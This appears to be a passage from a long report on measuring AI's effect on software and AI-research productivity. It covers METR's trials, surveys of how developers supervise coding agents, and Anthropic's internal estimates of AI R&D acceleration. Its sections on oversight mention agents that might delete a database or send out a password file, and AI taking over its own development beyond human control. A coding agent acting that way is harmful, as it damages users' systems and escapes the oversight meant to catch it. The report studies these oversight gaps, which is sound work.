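These figures are not perfectly comparable. The developers made a forecast for each task, but afterwards each gave a single overall estimate, some possibly weeks after their last task. But these differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap of 39 percentage points.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told an IBM newsletter that their work does not fully explain the gap, according to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* People may mistake less effort for less time. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Time savings are also hard to judge when you never do the same task twice.

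Developers were wrong about AI's overall effect on their speed, but they had some idea of which tasks it would suit. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. Because developers misjudged the overall effect, anyone who relies on workers' reports of their own speed, including AI companies that survey their staff, has to worry about whether workers have mistaken a slowdown for a speedup.

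### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it did not help. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for a tool to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line of code has to stay in to handle old data. The AI's code was also often unusable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

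The researchers caution that these explanations are speculative, because each depends on comparing small groups of tasks. For example, the only developer known to have used Cursor for more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others just needed more practice. But after publication, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

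The 19% result applies to developers using early-2025 AI tools on code they already knew well, not to AI and programming in general. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. The researchers warned at the time that AI might considerably speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might help even these developers.

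### Different headlines from the same 246 tasks

METR published the data for each task, so an independent researcher could rerun the analysis. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reproduced the original figures exactly and showed that other reasonable ways of summarising the data give different results.

The regression on log time estimates a geometric mean, in which a task that takes half as long cancels out one that takes twice as long, however many hours each involves. A manager may care more about total hours. As an invented example, take two tasks:

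| | Without AI | With AI | Time with AI ÷ time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.5 |
| Long task | 10 hours | 15 hours | 1.5 |
| Total | 11 hours | 15.5 hours | 1.41 |

The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.87, so AI makes the typical task 13% shorter. But total hours rise by 41%. The ordinary average of the ratios is exactly 1, which would suggest that AI makes no difference. All three calculations are correct, and a reader who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

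In METR's data the summaries at least agree on the direction:

| Summary of the change in time with AI | Adjusted for forecasts | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | +18.8% | +23.0% |
| Total hours | +24.0% | +33.7% |

The adjusted figures, 19% and 24%, are more credible because the others include the chance difference in difficulty. In the invented example, the summaries disagree because AI slows the long task and speeds up the short one. Lijo found little evidence of this pattern in METR's data, but completion times varied more when developers could use AI. A few very slow tasks add a lot to total hours but count for less in an average of logarithms.

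Becker and colleagues had reported the unadjusted 34% themselves, along with several alternative estimates, and Lijo considers their choice defensible. Total hours is the better summary for deciding how many hours to budget, while the geometric mean is more useful to a developer who wonders how AI will affect a typical task.

Lijo also questions how certain the slowdown is. With only 16 developers, one unusual person can strongly affect the result. He recalculated it 16 times, leaving out a different developer each time, and used the variation to calculate a new confidence interval. It runs from −0.2% to +41.6%, so it just includes no slowdown. He takes this as a sign that the result is sensitive to the method and does not claim to have refuted METR. By his calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% slowdown would take about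 1,350 tasks and correspondingly more developers.

His most striking finding is that the data are compatible with AI having saved time on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is so wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Suppose two tasks without AI took 1 and 3 hours, and two similar tasks with AI took 2 and 4 hours. AI might turn a 1-hour task into a 2-hour one and a 3-hour task into a 4-hour one, so that it never helps. Or it might turn the 1-hour task into a 4-hour one and cut the 3-hour task to 2 hours, so that it helps half the time. The recorded times and the average slowdown would be the same in both cases. More tasks would make the average more precise but would not show which of these possibilities is true.

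### Faster work with more mistakes

The title of Lijo's paper comes from an anecdote about Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo argues that researchers who time AI-assisted work should also count the mistakes that get through, because people can easily save time by not checking their work.

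METR's trial has only a rough measure of this. Developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes correcting their code after review when they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. The projects also had strict reviewers who sent back poor work, so the time spent correcting it counted towards the total time for each task. A safety team may have no such reviewers, and a fault that its members miss might have no consequences until after the release.

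To compare minutes saved with mistakes let through, Lijo proposes a break-even cost:

break-even cost per mistake = minutes saved per task / extra mistakes per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra mistakes per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if a mistake takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applies this formula to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and others chose a task because GPT-4 handled it badly, then gave it to management consultants. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes, and only 60% were right. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if a mistake took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which is longer than the consultants without AI needed for the whole task.

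The formula is sensible for mistakes that somebody can find and fix. It is much less helpful when a safety test misses a dangerous capability, because nobody knows how many minutes to count for that mistake. Still, recording errors as well as time would at least keep a safety team from judging a tool a success when it had only made the team careless.

### Developers who would not work without AI

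METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. The coin again decided task by task, but the pay was now $50 an hour. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, the researchers announced that the results were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. METR (2026) published these estimates in the same update of 24 February:

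| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the follow-up's estimates is clearly different from zero, but the evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. If the first trial and the returning developers' results were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This calculation is rough because the same people took part in both, and the pay and the kinds of task had changed along with the AI tools. The size of the effect also depends on how the results are summarised. Lijo, who counts nine returning developers in the data, puts the reduction in their total hours at 25% instead of 18%.

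The main problem was that developers did not want to give up AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Others submitted their tasks but were less likely to finish those randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

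An invented example shows how this distorts the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would shorten 60 of them by 10% and the other 40 by 60%, saving 30 hours, or 30%. If the developer keeps back 30 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial covers 70 tasks and measures a saving of 12 hours, or 17%. The estimate is too low even if the coin flips are fair, because the developer withholds those tasks before any coin is flipped.

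However, developers' refusal to work without AI is poor evidence that AI makes them faster. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about how much AI helped them, so the tasks missing from the second may have been no better suited to AI than the rest. Developers might also avoid working without AI because they find it unpleasant, not because it is slow. Most of the first trial's participants kept using Cursor afterwards, even though AI had slowed them down on average.

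But the objection is limited, because developers in the first trial had a fair idea of which tasks AI suited best. An outside analysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), found something similar. It estimates that AI shortened tasks by 6% overall and by 12% where developers had forecast a substantial time saving. If the missing tasks resembled those with a substantial forecast saving, leaving them out would have made AI look less useful than it was. METR agrees on the direction of the bias but notes that it seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

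The lower pay probably made the problem worse, since $50 an hour is less compensation for giving up a favourite tool. It also makes the two trials harder to compare. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it unclear how much time to report. If an agent runs for 40 minutes and the developer spends five minutes giving it instructions, the developer could reasonably report five minutes or 45.

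METR has not always described the results with the same caution. In its update, it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster developers have become. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the same period, says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", before warning that the method has become unreliable. Developers probably did get more out of AI in late 2025 than at the start of the year. METR thinks so too, but it bases that view on conversations with participants. Such accounts call for caution because developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

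### Comparing two models on one task

In the February update, METR listed several ways to change the design. Shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to follow the rules. Randomly assigning people instead of tasks would stop participants from withholding particular tasks. But people who refuse to give up AI for half their work are even less likely to give it up completely, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Another option was to give everybody the same task. METR also planned to analyse records of how developers use AI, improve its questionnaires and test what AI agents can do alone.

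METR later tried a version of that option in a pilot, described in the research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

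Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, so nobody had to agree to work without one, and nobody could hold back a favourite task. A lab could compare two AI assistants for its safety reviewers in the same way, without asking any reviewer to read reports unaided. However, the pilot does not estimate how much either model helps compared with working without AI, so its result cannot replace the 19% figure or extend it to newer tools.

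The pilot also lacks the main strength of the 2025 trial, in which developers worked on their own tasks. Becker and colleagues had criticised earlier experiments for relying on artificial exercises. Spending eight hours speeding up a training script is much closer to real AI research than building a basic web server, but it is still one task, and models can differ greatly in what they are good at. The script's running time is also an unusually clear measure of success. METR published the work as an unpolished note that had less review than its research posts, so the figure of 1.8 is best treated as the result of a first test of the method.

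## How developers supervise coding agents

METR's trials measured how quickly developers worked with AI, but speed is only part of what matters when a coding agent does most of the work. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks itself, using tools such as a terminal. The developer who assigned the task is often expected to notice if the agent makes a mistake or does something nobody authorised, so supervising it is safety work, even if the developer doesn't think of it that way.

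A coding agent can do damage that doesn't show in the finished code, so reading the code is not enough. The agent might delete a database while testing a new feature, or send the contents of a password file to an outside service. Agents may ask permission before such actions, and the developer often has to decide while working on something else.

The developer using a coding agent may be the only person who reviews its code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 21% said they relied on another developer when reviewing agent-written code, although half required extra human review for high-risk changes. About a third worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm.

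### Three ways to study supervision

Researchers published three studies of this work in 2026, each using a different method. For the first, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (June 2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent ran, and let them explain what oversight meant to them. The researchers worked at Microsoft. So did 12 of the developers, because confidentiality agreements and competition made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe work with older and weaker agents.

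For *The Work Behind Delegation* (September 2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 developers over Zoom. Each developer worked on a task from their own project for about 40 minutes, using their usual tools and thinking aloud, then spent half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers could compare each diagram with the session and add steps that the developer had left out. They also read 102 Reddit threads about coding agents.

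Wu and colleagues published their survey in November. They recruited 124 respondents through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, and half the sample used agents every day. They rejected 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. One rejected answer to an open question began "A strong survey response would be:". Strict screening was sensible, but it may have removed some honest fast readers and missed some bots.

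### One task from setup to final check

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a button that lets customers delete their accounts. Before describing the task, the developer can limit what the agent may do. One of Dhanorkar's interviewees kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had mostly left the default settings alone. In Wu's survey, 53% of respondents restricted agents' access and 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions. The interviews help explain why some developers do little at this stage. One interviewee was using an agent that another team had set up and didn't think they could choose the model.

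The developer then has to plan the details, such as whether deleting an account also deletes old invoices and what happens if a refund is pending. An agent without instructions will decide for itself, and one interviewee complained that it might forget the decision hours later and make a different one. Park's participants revised their plans several times, often with an agent's help. The researchers had started from Sheridan's model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, in which people first make a plan and then translate it into commands. With coding agents these steps merged, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language. This saves work, but it removes a chance for the developer to notice a gap in the plan.

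Developers can follow an agent's commands and reasoning while it works, but Dhanorkar's interviewees rarely did. Park's participants alternated between watching and waiting, and while waiting they planned another task or, in one case, watched YouTube. The interview study lists four kinds of oversight (setting limits, planning, monitoring and reviewing). Waiting isn't among them, perhaps because people asked about oversight don't think to mention time spent on something else. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The three findings conflict less than they seem to, because the interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and a survey respondent who glances at the screen now and then could truthfully report watching.

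Survey respondents stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). This may be because risky commands are rarer. Either way, the developer in the example is probably more likely to stop an agent for redesigning the whole settings page than for touching the wrong database.

When the agent has finished, the developer can read the changed lines, run tests and try the button. Interviewees described four rules of thumb that made this quicker:

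- if the agent's plan looks right, assume it followed the plan;
- if the code passes its tests, treat it as correct;
- skim the output and the agent's summary for anything odd;
- trust the agent on subjects you don't know.

All four rules can fail here. The agent might delete invoices that the plan said to keep, and the tests might check that the customer's account is deleted but not that other accounts remain. The last rule is the most worrying because it means developers do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

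Dhanorkar and colleagues call such shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than signs of laziness. That seems right for a prototype but is harder to accept for code that could harm someone, a distinction interviewees also made. One read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. Developers may not be able to do this for long, though, since 69% of Wu's respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce.

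If developers find a fault, they either give the agent new instructions or fix the code by hand. Park and colleagues observed that developers review the code again in both cases. Interviewees disliked this step because they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. At the end, some of Park's participants added what they had learned to an instruction file for the next task.

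Park's team could see more clearly than an interviewer how these steps connect, but participants may have taken more care than usual because they were being watched. The researchers had also shown participants Sheridan's model before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. The Reddit posters were not in a study, but the researchers chose the threads that discussed supervision most, so the posters probably take more interest in it than the average developer.

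### Approving actions without a close look

In their survey, Wu and colleagues asked how often respondents approved seven types of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manager therefore can't assume that someone who reads code carefully also reads permission requests carefully.

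The 61% sounds more alarming than it should, because a respondent had seven chances to be included in it. For single types of action, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even if it had been only 21% for every type, and the answers had been independent, the share for at least one type would have been:

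1 − (1 − 0.21)^7 = 0.81

The actual figure for the whole sample was lower, at 64%, because the same people tended to be relaxed about several types. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is reasonable, so the 21% for sensitive files is a better sign of a safety problem.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

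These are correlations, and people who tick many boxes on one question may tick many on the next. Some developers may also approve quickly because they are watching the agent and can interrupt it. Still, the result gives little reason to think that telling developers about incidents would be enough to make them careful. Similarly, reminding Cowgill's engineers about bias did little to reduce it in their algorithms.

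Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should show what an action will change before asking for approval, and that teams should review records of agents' actions alongside the code. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited those actions. These figures are all self-reported and may be inaccurate, since developers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed.

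### Twice as many changes at one company

Company records avoid that problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can discuss before someone merges it. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

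The main results come from the 564 developers with at least three active months. On average, they wrote 2.09 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
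| Share with a comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI doesn't account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated an increase of 1.46 times. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

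The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5. If all these figures cover the same periods, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39 = 1.67), while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 0.32 / 0.11 = 9.0). The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

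### What merge and revert rates miss

A company may not be able to tell from its merge and revert rates alone whether review is working as well as before. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, which fell from 91% to 85%, as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. They warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because lenient reviewers also merge pull requests. The small fall is also hard to interpret. The share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, perhaps because reviewers rejected more or because developers abandoned more of what their agents had tried.

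Reverts are more informative, but someone has to notice a fault before undoing it. Roughly:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone notices × chance that they undo the change instead of patching it

Suppose 2% of changes are faulty, people notice half of these, and they undo half of the ones they notice. The revert rate is then 0.5%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4% but people notice only a quarter of them, and still undo half of those, the revert rate remains 0.5%.

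He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored changes soon after merging them. In the following two weeks, developers were no more likely to open a pull request fixing a bug in the same part of the company's code than one adding a feature there. However, the researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old bugs or new ones introduced by the agents. They reasonably take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and accept that they could have missed slower damage to the code.

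Measures of the review itself are more direct, but also imperfect. He's team counted any review with a human-written comment as substantive, so a review that said only "looks good" would count, but a line-by-line reading that produced no comments would not. AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, but went through no more rounds of revision. A separate study, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. More rounds could mean worse code or more demanding reviewers.

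Public projects have the same problem. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, and 61% of them had no recorded review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Maintainers may still have read some of these changes without leaving a comment.

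*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations with AI projects and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no trace of AI, so AI authorship is not necessarily the cause of the decline. AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive a human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may have accounted for much of it.

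### Whether AI help weakens a reviewer's understanding

Reviewers can catch subtle faults only if they understand the code. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 engineers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience, before building an agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. In Wu's larger survey, half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

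Randomised experiments can test whether AI help causes such a loss. In January 2026 Shen and Tamkin reported one in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) relates, those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The standardised effect was:

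d = difference between the group averages / standard deviation = 0.738

If the scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who handed the work over to AI learned less than those who stayed engaged in the work. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the ones who learned more may already have been keener to learn.

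Other trials have found mixed effects of AI on learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the initial difference may not have been learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites trials totaling 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but made people worse at working without it afterwards (d ≈ −0.42). This harm occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

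People who use a coding agent usually ask it for a solution, so the less favourable results seem more relevant to supervision. They are still indirect evidence, because none of these trials measured whether people who had relied on AI later missed more faults in code. Taking a quiz about a new library also differs from reviewing a change to a project the reviewer has known for years.

### How often reviewers catch faults

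No adequate controlled experiment seems to have measured how often people catch faults in agent-written code. Watching ordinary work is a poor substitute because serious faults and harmful requests are probably rare. If one approval request in 1,000 were harmful and a developer received 50 a day, the developer would see a harmful one about every 20 working days. At that rate, Park's team would have been very unlikely to see one in a 40-minute session, and might not have recognised it if they had.

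An experiment can include known faults, but it also needs sound changes, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. Two figures are therefore necessary:

detection rate = faulty changes rejected / faulty changes reviewed

false alarm rate = sound changes rejected / sound changes reviewed

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested language models as code reviewers by giving them correct patches and plausible but wrong ones. In one setting, a model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A score based only on the decision to accept or reject would not distinguish these 16 reviews from ones that missed the defect. False alarms were also difficult to score. Across the models, 24 of the 27 rejections of supposedly correct patches pointed to a real defect, and in most of these cases the project's official fix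 had the same defect.

An experiment with human reviewers should therefore record their reasons as well as their decisions, and have experts recheck apparent false alarms. It could also test how well reviewers approve or reject an agent's actions, by mixing a few harmful requests into a simulated session and varying the total number of requests. Wu and colleagues suspect that developers check requests less closely as the number grows. If so, an agent that asks permission for everything could be less safe than one that asks only about actions that might do real damage.

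## How AI companies measure their own research work

A company that makes a coding agent can study the agent's use more closely than outsiders can, because it employs many of the users and keeps the logs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the labs. Anthropic also uses such evidence in safety decisions. It worries that AI systems could become harder for people to understand or control as they take over more of their developers' research.

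### Anthropic's study of its own staff

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in February and August.

On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Anthropic describes this as a more than twofold increase in both measures. Taken literally, though, the productivity estimates mean that a person's output rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would have been without AI, an increase of 25%.

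More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Interviewees tended to hand over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and to keep design decisions for themselves. Some used Claude mainly on subjects they knew, so they could tell when it was wrong, while others used it on unfamiliar subjects to save time. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", because only an experienced person would have seen the problem. Another interviewee worried that fading skills would make it harder to supervise Claude safely, and some solved problems without AI to stay in practice.

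The survey is less informative about how much of Claude's work went unchecked. Anthropic notes that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking, and others to mean a light check.

In the transcripts, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August, while the number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Anthropic concludes that Claude requires less oversight, but engineers would also send fewer messages if they had stopped reading the output. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know how many faults engineers missed, which it does not report.

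Anthropic acknowledges the study's weaknesses. It got 68 responses by posting the survey in internal chat channels and another 64 by messaging 207 people directly, so people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer. It interviewed the first 53 who responded. The answers weren't anonymous (the first item in the *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name), so some employees may have hesitated to tell their employer that its main product slowed them down.

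Respondents also had to remember how much they had used AI a year before, and chose from bands 20 percentage points wide. If Anthropic calculated the 28% average from the midpoint of each band, the exact average could be anywhere from about 18% to 38%.

Anthropic acknowledges that developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed. It suggests that its own staff may have learned which tasks to give Claude, a skill it says the trial did not account for. But METR's developers could also choose not to use AI on any task they thought it would do badly. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after the company adopted Claude Code. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but like other counts of code, it is easy to inflate.

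### Sixteen employees and a safety decision

In February 2026 Anthropic used a much smaller staff survey to help judge how dangerous a model was. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 with a *System Card* (2026) and had to assess whether the model could do the work of Anthropic's own researchers. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer rule this out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

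The key question was whether Opus 4.6 was likely to become a "drop-in L4" within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. A drop-in L4 could take over the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher as it stands. The company concluded that the model could not easily automate such jobs, and that the risk from its models automating research was very low.

METR's review assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey, because one of the 16 respondents never directly said that the chance was below 50%. One missing answer makes little difference to the count, but it matters that the original account didn't tell readers about it, since the whole survey would have fit on one page.

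METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey behind the conclusion had a small sample and a coarse question, and METR's earlier research had found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. METR also objected to the survey's framing and to the company's argument based on it, which did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it can replace a researcher.

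The question is seriously flawed because it is too coarse, even if every employee answers honestly. Suppose each of the 16 employees thinks there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. All of them will put the chance below 50%, and the company can report a unanimous result, even though a 40% chance would hardly support a rating of "very low" risk. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by asking each employee for a probability, and could then have compared the answers with what happened three months later.

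Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey. "We're relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions," he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He still thought Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it had, and he considered every other company's system worse.

It is reasonable to ask staff, because people who use a model all day may notice that it loses track of a long project, which a short test would miss. But employees know that their answers could delay a release, and some may be reluctant to predict that a model will soon be able to do a colleague's job. An anonymous survey of 100 employees with several specific questions would be much better than asking 16 people about one threshold.

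### From opinions to rates of progress

Anthropic's later assessments put more weight on how fast its research was moving. The company claimed that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, made staff about four times as productive. It argued that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both claims. Its author would expect much faster progress if the fourfold figure were real, and guesses that a fivefold speedup in research labour would be enough to double progress.

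Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps explain how the estimates can differ so much. If AI makes only part of the work faster, the rest limits the total gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from Anthropic, where Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

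In this simple model, the overall pace doubles with a 40-fold uplift if AI speeds up 51% of the work (p), or with a fivefold uplift if it speeds up 63%. A difference of 12 percentage points in p therefore changes the uplift needed by a factor of eight. With the fourfold uplift that Anthropic claimed, the overall speed-up would be about 1.6 if p were 51% and 1.9 if it were 63%. Real research is more complicated, since staff can change what they work on when one part becomes faster, but a productivity figure alone is still not enough to work out the overall speed-up.

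Anthropic also looked for a change in the trend of its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's estimates for Mythos Preview had scores rising at 1.86 or 4.28 times the earlier rate, depending on when the new trend was assumed to have begun.

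For example, a developer's models might gain 5 points every six months for a year and a half, and then 5 points in two months. An analyst who starts the new trend at the beginning of those two months finds that the rate of progress tripled. An analyst who starts it six months earlier finds a gain of 10 points in eight months, which is only 1.5 times the old rate.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that estimates kept rising in the autumn. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added an outside estimate based on access to internal evidence.

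| Assessment | What it estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher | Staff survey taken to mean no |
| Mythos Preview | Staff productivity | About 4 times |
| Mythos Preview | Rate of capability gains compared with the earlier trend | 1.86 or 4.28 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up | At least 1.5 times |
| A later Haiku model | Speed-up | About 1.7 times |
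| METR, November 2026 | Rate of capability gains compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) |

The rows measure different things, so the table does not show a steady acceleration. A doubling of capability gains could also have causes other than AI, such as more computing power. METR thinks AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration.

Part of the latest increase came from counting models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework.

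### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed figures that labs could publish regularly. One of them is its R&D Automation Index, a prototype for measuring how much of its AI research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives figures from which the following shares can be worked out:

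| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to limited help | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything, including finding the problem and deploying the solution | None |

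In February the share at AL4 had been under 1%. Anthropic produced the ratings by having its own models assess internal work records, including Slack messages. A model can read far more records than a person can, but it may misjudge who did the work. If an engineer solves the hard part of a problem in conversation and then asks Claude to write it up, the record may overstate Claude's contribution.

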